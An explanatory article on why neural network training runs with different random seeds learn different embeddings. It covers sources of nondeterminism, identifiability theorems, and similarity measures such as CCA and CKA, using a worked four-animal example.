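# Seed variance and ensemble size in neural representations: why training runs disagree and which distances to trust

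## What does it mean for two learned embeddings to disagree?

An embedding is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a trained neural network assigns to an item such as a word, an image or a node in a graph. The term also covers the whole set of vectors that one network assigns to a collection of items. Search engines and recommendation systems use embeddings to find similar items, and neuroscientists compare them with brain recordings. In most of these uses, the distances between vectors matter more than the individual numbers, because items whose vectors are close together count as similar.

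Training a network involves chance. If an engineer trains the same design twice on the same data, the two networks usually perform about equally well but assign different vectors to the same items. Some of that difference is harmless, like turning a map upside down, but some of it changes which items are close to each other. A conclusion about similarity then depends on which network the engineer kept.

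### How a network turns an item into a vector

A neural network is made of layers that each take in a list of numbers and put out another. A layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum. The network receives an image as the brightness of its pixels and a word as its position in a vocabulary list. The word's position picks out one row in a table of weights, and in the simplest word models that row is the word's embedding. In deeper networks the output of any layer can serve as the embedding, so one network may produce a dozen embeddings of the same image.

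*The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier, 2026) defines embeddings for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links, such as scientific papers joined by citations. An embedding is a function φ: V → ℝᴰ that maps each node in the set V to a list of D numbers, where D is the dimension. The paper's embeddings range from 4 to 4,096 dimensions. The definition doesn't specify where a node should go, so its position is determined by training.

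Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For an image classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct category, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training starts from random weights. The program computes the loss on a small batch of examples, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, changes every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. One complete training from start to finish is a run. The loss usually depends only on the outputs, so training affects the positions of the vectors only through their effect on the outputs.

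People read meaning into distances between word embeddings because of the distributional hypothesis, which says that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. CUHK's *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2022), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which both appear near words like "eye" and "examined". A network that must predict a word's context from its vector can predict well by giving those two words similar vectors. For images, the argument is that if a layer processes two pictures in nearly the same way, its outputs for them will be nearly the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) adds a practical argument. Some successful methods for generating and restyling images judge how alike two pictures are by their distance inside a trained network, which would hardly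 work if the distances meant nothing.

Users of Gensim, a widely used software library for word vectors, regularly ask its developers why training twice on the same text produces different vectors. Gensim's *Recipes & FAQ* answers that this is not a bug. A word has no single correct position, only a position at useful distances and directions from the other words in the same run.

### What the seed controls

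A computer produces its "random" numbers with a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed gives the same sequence, and so the same random choices, *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes, provided that everything else in the environment is the same too. What the sequence decides depends on the method:

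- The initial weights. Most networks start from small random values, often from a bell curve centred on zero.
- The order of the training data. Programs commonly reshuffle the examples before every epoch, meaning every full pass through the data, and this also settles which examples share a batch.
- Random alterations of the examples, such as cropping an image or flipping it left to right.
- Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that it does not come to rely too heavily on any one unit.
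- Sampled negatives. Many word and graph methods learn by telling true pairs (two words that occur together, two nodes with a link) from false ones, and they draw the false pairs at random.
- Sampled neighbourhoods. Some graph methods look at only a random selection of each node's neighbours, or explore the graph by random walks.

Word models have a few more sources of randomness. Gensim's implementation of word2vec, the best-known word-embedding method, randomly varies how many neighbouring words it uses and randomly skips some occurrences of very common words.

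### What the seed does not control

Two runs can differ even with the same seed. One cause is multithreading, in which several threads of a program process the training text at once and update the same weights. The order of the updates depends on what else the computer is doing, so it changes from run to run. For this reason, Gensim gives different vectors even though it seeds its random numbers by default. Three of the five graph methods in the study by Schumacher and colleagues also train with several threads.

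Another cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip used for most training, splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware and sometimes on timing. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the neural network framework PyTorch, one common GPU library may also time several algorithms and keep the fastest, so timing noise can change which algorithm it uses from one run to the next.

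Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed produces different random numbers on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU and an ordinary processor, because chips from different makers have their own random number generators. They distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives bit-identical results on different hardware. A framework's "deterministic mode" offers at most determinism.

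In some cases, engineers can now make repeated training runs identical, even on GPUs. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on an ordinary processor were identical once the researchers had fixed every random choice, but on a GPU the weights drifted apart within 100 steps, which the researchers regarded as unavoidable. *eTracer* (2026), a paper about tying statements to their evidence, describes repeated GPU runs with bit-identical losses and final weights, on matching hardware and with deterministic settings switched on. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model of 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay any step on quite different hardware and get exactly the same bits. They fixed the order of every sum and used the same sequence of random numbers on every machine, which made training slower.

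A repeatable run is still only one run, and a different seed would give a different result. Gensim's developers advise against forcing determinism on word vectors because it hides this variation without reducing it.

A rounding error can make two training runs disagree about as much as different initial weights do. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 networks for each on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. When only the initial weights varied, two networks gave different answers on 10.7% of the test images on average. When the only variation came from the low-level GPU library, the figure was 10.5%. Changing a single initial weight by the smallest amount the number format allows produced roughly as much variability as any other source. Whether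 a study varied the initial weights, the order of the data or both therefore matters less than one might think.

### Coordinates and arrangement

Suppose a very small network has embedded four animals in two dimensions, at the corners of a rectangle:

cat (0, 0), dog (1, 0), lion (0, 2), wolf (1, 2).

The cat is at distance 1 from the dog and 2 from the lion. The distance from cat to wolf, across the diagonal, is √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24.

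A second run gives the same rectangle after a quarter turn about its centre. The cat is now at (1.5, 0.5), the dog at (1.5, 1.5), the lion at (−0.5, 0.5) and the wolf at (−0.5, 1.5). All eight coordinates have changed, but the distances between the animals have not. Comparing the two lists number by number would wrongly suggest that the runs had nothing in common. Kornblith and colleagues state the general rule that rotations and reflections preserve the distances between examples.

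A third run leaves the rectangle upright but shrinks its second axis by a factor of four, so its height is 0.5 instead of 2. The cat and the dog have not moved. The lion is at (0, 0.5) and the wolf is at (1, 0.5).

| Pair | First run | Rotated run | Flattened run |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lion and wolf | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat and lion | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| dog and wolf | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
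| cat and wolf | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| dog and lion | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.12 |

Half of the points have kept their exact coordinates, but every animal has a new nearest neighbour. In the first run, the cat's nearest neighbour was the dog, and a researcher might have concluded that the network groups animals into pets and wild animals. In the flattened run, it is the lion, and the same researcher would conclude that the network groups them into the cat family and the dog family. Both readings are sensible, so neither result would look wrong to someone who had seen only one of them.

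Two embeddings disagree, in the sense that matters here, when the pattern of distances among their items differs. A difference in coordinates alone doesn't count, so only the flattened run disagrees with the first. Enlarging the whole rectangle uniformly is an intermediate case. It changes every distance by the same factor and leaves every nearest neighbour in place, so most comparisons ignore it, though this depends on the measure of disagreement.

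Researchers usually write an arrangement as a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a square table with one row and one column for each item, where each cell holds the distance between two items. The cat's row is 0, 1, 2, 2.24 in the first run and 0, 1, 0.5, 1.12 in the flattened run. The diagonal is all zeros because every item is at distance 0 from itself, and the table is symmetric across the diagonal, so four items give six separate distances and n items give n(n − 1)/2.

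The RDM comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry* that comparing the activity of two brains directly requires working out which cell in one corresponds to which cell in the other. Comparing their tables of distances does not, because both tables have the same rows and columns. Two runs of a network can be compared in the same way, although unit 17 in one has no particular relation to unit 17 in the other, and so can two networks with different numbers of units.

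### Equal performance, different arrangements

How well a network does its task often hardly varies between seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Its average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across runs. Most of that spread came from which images happened to be in the test set. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the best quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. But Jordan found real differences in quality between runs when the test images came from a different source than the training images, and in some unstable cases of fine-tuning (further training of a finished network on a new task).

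But many arrangements can give the same accuracy. In the rectangle, a classifier could separate the pets from the wild animals with 100% accuracy by drawing a horizontal line at height 1 in the first run and at height 0.25 in the flattened run. The same thing happens in networks of realistic size. In *Beware of the beginnings*, Mehrer, Kriegeskorte and Kietzmann (2018) trained two image networks from different initial weights and got accuracies of 76% and 76.5%, but the networks' RDMs resembled each other less and less from the early layers to the late ones. By the later layers, the mismatch was about as large as that between two networks with the same initial weights but entirely different training photographs. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with ten networks per design and 1,000 test images (499,500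 distances per network and layer) and found the same pattern.

Schumacher and colleagues call agreement between runs in their predictions functional stability, and agreement in their embeddings representational stability. Either can be high while the other is low.

Models that perform almost equally well in pretraining can learn different embeddings and then generalize differently after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, never with its coordinates, so a model had to build its own map. Across 278 runs that differed only in initial weights and data order, the final losses were within 5% of one another, yet the internal maps differed. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model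 to compute the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning example took all four cities either from the Americas or from the rest of the world, and the test mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed cases ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 across runs.

One experiment tested whether the internal map was responsible by continuing the original training of two runs that had done badly, with an added penalty for differences between their vectors and those of a run that had done well. After fine-tuning with the penalty still in place, the two runs scored 0.28 and 0.27. Training the same two runs to copy the good model's outputs instead of its vectors brought their predictions closer to the good model's but left their scores at about 0.07.

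## Why does training on the same data not fix the arrangement?

The loss depends only on a network's outputs. Many arrangements produce equally good outputs, and some produce identical outputs, so the random choices in a training run determine which of these arrangements the network learns.

### Changes that leave every prediction the same

A network with one hidden layer between its input and output computes h = σ(Wx), where x is the input, W is a table of weights and σ is a simple function applied to each entry of Wx. The output is Vh, where V is another table of weights. Swapping two rows of W and the matching two columns of V makes two hidden units trade places. The output stays the same for every input because it sums the same terms in a different order. A layer of 128 units has 128! possible orders, a number with 216 digits, and the loss is identical for all of them.

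Reordering the units doesn't change the distances between vectors. It shuffles the coordinates of every vector in the same way, and a distance sums squared differences over all coordinates, so their order doesn't matter. Reordering explains why unit 17 in one run has no particular counterpart in another, but not why the arrangements disagree.

The last layer allows a more troublesome change. Most classifiers and language models end in the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x), its embedding, and it also holds one vector g(y) for each possible answer y, such as a category or a next word. These output vectors are also called unembeddings. The score of an answer is the dot product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

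p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all answers y′.

Now multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix A (one whose effect another matrix can undo) and every output vector by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ. The new score is

(A f(x)) · (A⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x)ᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ g(y) = f(x) · g(y).

The scores, probabilities and loss are all unchanged. But the distance between two embeddings changes from |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| to |A(f(x₁) − f(x₂))|, and the two distances are equal for all pairs only if A is a rotation or a reflection.

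In the four-animal example from the previous section, we get the flattened run's animal positions by multiplying those of the first run by a matrix A, which keeps the horizontal axis and divides the vertical axis by four. Suppose the first run's output vector for "wild animal" was (0, 1), so the lion, at (0, 2), scored 2. In the flattened run the lion is at (0, 0.5) and the output vector is (0, 4), so the score is still 0.5 × 4 = 2. The two runs give the same probability for every animal, but the lion's nearest neighbour is the wolf in one and the cat in the other.

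Equal loss does not make every A equally likely. Suppose one step of training moves an embedding by −η∇, where ∇ is the slope of the loss and η is the step size. In the transformed network the slope is A⁻ᵀ∇, and translating the step back with A⁻¹ gives −ηA⁻¹A⁻ᵀ∇. The two steps agree for every slope only when A is a rotation or a reflection. A stretched copy of a network makes the same predictions at first but learns differently. Kornblith and colleagues give this as one reason to ignore rotations when comparing networks and to count stretches as real differences. The argument implies that training can reach some arrangements more easily than others, but it does not single one out.

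### What equal predictions guarantee

Statisticians call a property of a model identifiable if all models that have learned the same distribution must agree on it. Embeddings are identifiable only up to an invertible linear map, a result known as the linear identifiability theorem. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem for models with the softmax form above, which include GPT-style language models and ordinary image classifiers.

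The proof is short. Pick one answer y₀ as a reference and write g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). When one subtracts log p(y₀ | x) from log p(y | x), the denominators cancel, which leaves

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · g₀(y).

If two models assign the same probabilities, the right-hand sides must match, so f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y), where the primes mark the second model. Let M be the dimension of the embeddings. Take M different answers and make their vectors g₀(y) the columns of a square matrix L, then build L′ from the second model's vectors for the same answers. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If L is invertible, f(x) = A f′(x) with A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ. Since A does not depend on x, one linear map takes the second model's embeddings to the first's for every input.

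The theorem's diversity condition requires M answers whose vectors g₀(y) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. It also requires M inputs whose embeddings, measured from a reference input, are linearly independent. Both requirements can be met only if there are more answers than dimensions. The language model GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 word pieces and embeddings of at most a few thousand dimensions.

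An image classifier with ten categories and a final layer of 512 units does not meet the condition, because its nine vectors g₀(y) span at most nine directions. Changes to the embeddings in the other 503 directions do not affect any prediction. Two such classifiers can therefore agree on every probability even when no linear map relates their embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues point to a weaker theorem for models that fail the condition, and they describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem.

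Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees fairly little. An invertible linear map preserves straight lines, midpoints and whether a flat boundary can separate two groups of items, but it can change distances, angles and nearest neighbours. The flattened rectangle is the original after such a map, so the theorem permits this kind of disagreement.

### Why nearly equal predictions guarantee less

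Two runs never learn exactly the same probabilities, so in practice the useful question is whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly linear agreement. The usual measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input it is

Σ p(y | x) · log( p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ), summed over all answers y,

and for a whole data set it is the average over inputs. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that it can be as small as one likes while the embeddings remain far from any linear relationship.

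KL divergence weights each answer by p(y | x), so differences between unlikely answers barely affect it. Suppose two models are given a photograph of a cat, and both assign "cat" a probability of 0.999. One assigns "dog" 0.000999 and "truck" 0.000001, and the other swaps those two numbers. The KL divergence is only about 0.007. But the embedding depends on differences of log-probabilities, as the proof above shows. The first model's log-probability for "dog" is 6.9 higher than for "truck", and the second model's is 6.9 lower, so the models embed the photograph on opposite sides of the boundary between "dog" and "truck".

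Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a construction:

1. Place the output vectors of all the answers around a circle at equal angles, each with length ρ.
2. Give every input an embedding that points in nearly the same direction as the output vector of its correct answer. The inputs then form one cluster per answer.
3. Build a second model by shuffling the answers around the circle and moving each cluster along with its output vector.
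4. Make ρ larger in both models and leave the embeddings where they are.

In both models the correct answer has the highest score for every input. As ρ grows, the gap between that score and the others grows in proportion, and the softmax pushes the probability of the correct answer towards 1. Both models then give nearly all the probability to the same answers, so the KL divergence between them goes to zero even though the embeddings don't change. The researchers measured the embeddings' similarity by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear map connects two embeddings and near 0 when they have almost no linear relationship.

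| Length of the output vectors (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

No linear map can undo the shuffle. An invertible linear map can turn, stretch and flip the plane, but it keeps directions around the origin in the same order, or reverses that order if it flips the plane. Ten clusters can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and no linear map turns one of these orders into another.

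A low training loss does not by itself guarantee that two models arrange their embeddings similarly. If a data set gives each input a single correct label, as most image collections do, two models can both have a loss arbitrarily close to zero and embeddings that are far from linearly related. Training longer or with a larger network may still bring the arrangements closer for other reasons.

### The same thing in trained networks

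A construction shows only that such pairs exist. To see whether training produces them, Nielsen and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds. They limited its embedding to two dimensions so that they could plot every cluster.

Two of these runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. In one run the truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other it lay between the automobiles and the horses. In all ten runs, automobiles were next to trucks and cats were next to dogs. Airplanes and birds were neighbours in five runs, frogs lay between them in four, and the order was different again in the remaining run.

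Nielsen and colleagues suggest that photographs of cats and dogs are so similar that a network would lose accuracy by placing them far apart, while several positions for the frogs work equally well. If so, the data determine only part of the arrangement.

The experiment shows only that equal performance allows different arrangements, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. The two runs performed equally well, but they had not learned nearly the same probabilities. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is large when guessing evenly among ten categories gives a loss of 2.3. Both networks had rather poor losses because they squeezed photographs into two dimensions.

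Yang and Park come closer to testing near-equality, because they trained two poor language models to copy a good one. Copying the outputs cut one model's KL divergence to the good model from 0.06 to 0.03 and the other's from 0.10 to 0.02. The copies then agreed with the good model on the most likely next symbol 83 to 84% of the time, up from 81%. Yet, as the previous section described, only copying the vectors improved the scores after fine-tuning. Those scores are only indirect evidence that the arrangements differed. The vectors also came from the fifth of six layers, which the identifiability theorem does not cover.

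Yang and Park also trained models on statements about cities as before, but with no statement relating a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. Each model formed a separate map of each group, and the data only weakly constrained how the two maps lay relative to each other. None of 30 fine-tuned runs scored above 0.20 on questions that mixed the groups. Giving the models the missing statements after pretraining did not fix this: the two maps smeared into each other without merging, and the score stayed at 0.11. The arrangement a network has already formed therefore limits how later data can change it.

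### A closeness that does carry over

Nielsen and colleagues looked for a measure of distance between distributions that does limit the difference between embeddings. Their log-likelihood-variance distance works on log-probabilities directly, without the factor that hides unlikely answers. For each answer y its main term is

√Var( log p(y | x) / ψ − log p′(y | x) / ψ′ ),

where the variance runs over the inputs x. The number ψ is the standard deviation, over the same inputs, of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), and ψ′ is the same quantity for the second model. Dividing by ψ and ψ′ puts the two models on a common scale. The full distance is the largest of these terms over the answers, along with similar terms that exchange the roles of inputs and answers and two minor ones that make it a proper mathematical distance. An answer with a probability of one in a million now counts as much as the most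 likely one. In the circle construction this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost ten-thousandfold.

They prove that if the distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the embeddings is at most 2Mε, where M is again the dimension. The measure compares the embeddings after multiplying them by Lᵀ, the matrix from the identifiability proof, and ignores rotations and changes of scale along each axis. Since the measure ranges from 0 to 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 in two dimensions, while the distance between the pair of CIFAR-10 runs was about 1.55. In 768 dimensions, a common size for small language models, the threshold is about 0.00065.

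The bound is also loose. When the researchers added noise to a model's embeddings until the distance reached 0.25, the dissimilarity stayed below 0.1, although the bound allows values up to 1. For trained networks of ordinary size, the theorem therefore shows what kind of closeness matters but doesn't guarantee that any two runs agree.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) studies the same problem using a simpler quantity, the difference between the two models' logits (their scores before the softmax). For this family of models, the logit distance is zero exactly when the embeddings match up to a linear map, and when it is small, the embeddings are close to such a match.

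The paper also recovers a guarantee for the KL divergence if every answer has probability at least τ. The dissimilarity is then at most a constant times (2|log τ|/√τ) times the square root of the KL divergence. When τ is one in a million, the factor in brackets is about 28,000, so the bound is useful only when the KL divergence is tiny. The circle construction falls outside this guarantee because no fixed τ holds as the output vectors grow longer and the probabilities of the wrong answers approach zero.

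Wider networks seem to agree more across training runs. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task, classifying points in a plane by their angle from the horizontal axis. They used 4, 6, 10 or 18 categories and five widths from 16 to 256 units per layer, with 20 seeds for each combination. As the networks got wider, the distance between runs fell on average and varied less, and the embeddings became more similar. Failed runs probably didn't produce this trend, because the researchers kept only networks with an accuracy above 90%, which mostly removed narrow ones that had failed. The inputs and embeddings had only two dimensions, so the finding may not carry over to large networks on real data.

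### How a seed selects one solution

Arithmetic gives a clear example of several good arrangements for one task. Suppose a network must add two numbers modulo 7, as on a clock with seven hours, where 5 + 4 gives 2. One solution places the numbers 0 to 6 on a circle, with the number a at k·a sevenths of a full turn. The angles of two numbers then add up to the angle of their sum, and a network can compute the new position from products of the old coordinates. This works for k = 1, 2 or 3, but each value puts the numbers in a different order around the circle:

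| k | Order around the circle | Neighbours of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 and 6 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2 | 2 and 5 |

The three circles solve the task equally well and share no neighbouring pairs. The number k is a Fourier frequency, which is how many full waves fit into the range of numbers.

Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) found in *Context Staircase* that different seeds lead to different frequencies. They trained small networks from very small random weights on number tasks such as x₁ + x₂ and (x₁ + x₂ + 1) mod N, and followed the number embeddings through training.

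In the early stage, the data determined the arrangement. Two numbers had similar embeddings if they tended to lead to the same answers. For ordinary addition, this put the numbers in order, because 3 and 4 lead to similar sums and 3 and 20 do not. For modular addition, every number leads to every answer equally often, so at this stage the numbers' vectors pointed almost the same way and the network learned nothing useful.

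Later in training, the embeddings began to reflect a richer statistic, the joint frequency of an answer and the other number in the sum. In ordinary addition, odd numbers separated from even ones. In one run on modular addition, the numbers formed a ring in which 20 followed 1 and 39 followed 20.

Yao and colleagues derive this order of events from the equations of training. Each gradient, the slope that training follows, is a sum of contributions from statistics that involve zero, one, two or more of the surrounding numbers. Each extra number multiplies a contribution by a factor the size of an embedding, so the simplest statistic dominates when the embeddings are tiny. As the weights grow, the statistics that involve more numbers take effect.

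To compare seeds, the researchers split the richer statistic into its Fourier frequencies. Each frequency gives its own table of similarities between numbers, and they checked which table best matched the similarities among the final embeddings. They did this for ten seeds on each of the two tasks, with the same data, architecture and settings. The best-matching frequency changed from seed to seed, and a plot of the embeddings closely resembled a plot of that frequency's component. The search excluded frequencies up to 10, so the result applies only to higher ones.

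The different arrangements therefore came from a set of options that the data supplied, and the seed determined which one a run took. The analysis does not explain why particular initial weights lead to one frequency and not another, because the gradient formula gives the available statistics but does not determine which of their frequencies a network learns. The analysis also assumes very small initial weights, and networks that start from larger ones may behave differently.

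### How far one changed weight goes

Which solution training reaches can depend on the last digits of a single weight. In one example, Summers and Dinneen changed a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313 and kept everything else identical. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass through the data, 2.33 after the second, and 10.42 after the third, when one network was at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. By the end of training both were at about 90%.

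In most other settings tested, the tiny change had about as much effect as varying every source of randomness. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, pairs of networks disagreed on 20.6% of images after the tiny change and 20.7% when every source varied. In a small language model, the figures were 17.7% and 17.4%. The effect was weaker on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where the tiny change produced 0.30% disagreement and varying every source produced 0.56%. In a layer-by-layer comparison of the networks' internal vectors, the similarity between two runs depended far more on the layer than on which source of randomness had varied.

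Networks without a hidden layer, by contrast, made identical predictions on every test image after the same tiny change. The loss of such a linear model is convex, shaped like a single bowl, so training reaches the bottom from any starting point. With one hidden layer added, the final accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points. A hidden layer introduces the symmetries described above, and the loss then has many separate low points. A small change early in training can send a run towards a different one.

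In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured when a small change to a network's weights matters. They trained a network to some point, copied it and slightly altered the copy's weights. They then trained both with the same sequence of data and random choices, so any difference between the two had to come from the alteration.

They then moved in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measured how much the loss rose along the way. They call this rise the barrier. If there is no barrier, the two networks lie in the same valley of the loss, while a high barrier means the networks ended up in different valleys.

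In a 20-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same change had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, changes had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to make any difference.

Kwok and colleagues also tested whether the diverged networks differed only in the order of their hidden units. They used an algorithm to search for the reordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together, but the barriers did not shrink. They acknowledge that a better search might find a reordering that works, but consider this unlikely because the same method does lower barriers between networks with different initial weights. The embeddings in the networks' last layers also differed more when the alteration was larger or came earlier, according to a measure that ignores reordering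 and rotation. Even pairs without a barrier did not have identical embeddings.

Kwok and colleagues made one small change to a run, removed all further randomness, and found that runs stop being sensitive to such changes within the first 0.5% of training. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the random choices differ at every later step. They found nearly as much variation in accuracy as when the choices differed from the start. The two results are compatible because a run can recover from one small change after the first moments of training and still drift under thousands of them. An engineer who wants two runs to agree would therefore have to control the randomness for much longer than the first few steps.

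Wide, shallow networks diverged less, which fits Nielsen and colleagues' finding that wide networks agree more with each other. Networks also diverged less with larger batches or a longer warm-up, a period at the start of training when the step size gradually increases. Combining a wide network with a longer warm-up reduced the barriers further but did not remove them when the alteration came at the very start. Two common techniques, weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, and the Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight, made the networks less stable.

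A trained network is usually a far more stable starting point than random weights, but more pretraining did not always make it more stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model BERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, the last was the least stable on two of the five tasks.

The comparison with the butterfly effect is only partly accurate. In a textbook chaotic system, a small difference grows exponentially, but neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially.

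### Initial weights or data order

A seed can fix both the initial weights and the order of the data. Studies that vary one at a time generally find that both matter, to a similar degree. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) combined three data orders with five sets of initial weights. Neither choice affected accuracy on data like the training data. On data of a different kind, accuracy varied about as much with the order as with the initial weights. Summers and Dinneen likewise found near-equal figures for every source of randomness in image classifiers.

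Varying one source at a time can be misleading, though, because the sources don't simply add up. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examines image generators, whose training has a third source of randomness: noise that the program adds to the images at every step. It scores the generators by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a trained network. Compared with runs where everything varied, the standard deviation of FID across runs was about 77% as large when only the noise varied and about 67% as large when only the initial weights varied.

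If the sources acted independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would add up to the total. But the squares of 0.77 and 0.67 already sum to 1.04, which leaves nothing for the data order to contribute. The effect of one source probably depends on the others, so each of these experiments counts the shared part again. The rankings of individual runs support this, since the same initial weights could be among the three best with one combination of data order and noise and among the three worst with another.

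Yang and Park tested this directly in their language models by combining the initial weights of each of ten runs with the data order of each. A run's original score after fine-tuning predicted neither how its initial weights would do with other data orders nor how its data order would do with other initial weights. Randomness in fine-tuning itself mattered much less. When they fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 different data orders each, only models near the boundary between good and bad results changed much. An engineer with a good run therefore cannot reproduce its quality by saving the initial weights and training again on the same data in a new order.

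## How is disagreement between two embeddings measured?

A similarity measure takes the vectors that two runs assign to the same items and returns one number. Every measure is designed to ignore some differences. Turning the rectangle of four animals changed all its coordinates but none of its distances, so a useful measure should give the original and the turned rectangle a perfect score. A measure is invariant to a transformation if the transformation never changes its score, which means it cannot distinguish two embeddings that differ only by that transformation (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023, in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*).

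Most researchers agree that a measure of disagreement should not change when an embedding is rotated or its units are reordered. They disagree about whether it should change under other invertible linear maps, which can flatten an embedding without changing any prediction. Anyone who uses distances between points in the embedding needs a measure that does change, because these maps can alter those distances.

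### Six measures applied to four animals

The measures below compare the first run, where the rectangle was 1 wide and 2 high, with the flattened run, where it was 1 wide and 0.5 high. The usual first step is to centre each embedding by subtracting its average item from every item, so that a shift of the whole embedding doesn't affect the comparison. The average animal is at (0.5, 1) in the first run and (0.5, 0.25) in the flattened run.

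| Animal | First run (X) | Flattened run (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (−0.5, −1) | (−0.5, −0.25) |
| dog | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, −0.25) |
| lion | (−0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 0.25) |
| wolf | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) |

X and Y are now matrices with one row per animal and one column per dimension. Several measures use the products XᵀX, YᵀY and XᵀY, whose entries are dot products of columns. Here all three products are diagonal, with entries (1, 4) for XᵀX, (1, 0.25) for YᵀY and (1, 1) for XᵀY.

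Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the items. It repeats this until it runs out of dimensions, keeping each new pair of sums uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. A common score is the mean of these correlations, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p. In the example, the horizontal coordinates are identical and the flattened vertical coordinate is a quarter of the original one, so both correlations are 1 and the score is 1.

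Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how strongly items resemble each other in the two runs, using dot products between their vectors. Its formula is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of items, of their dot product in one run times their dot product in the other. For the rectangles it is 1² + 1² = 2, and the denominator is √(1² + 4²) · √(1² + 0.25²) = 4.25, so CKA is 0.47. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks, show that it resembles CCA with each direction weighted by its variance. The first run has 80% of its variance in the vertical direction, and the flattened run has 80% in the horizontal direction.

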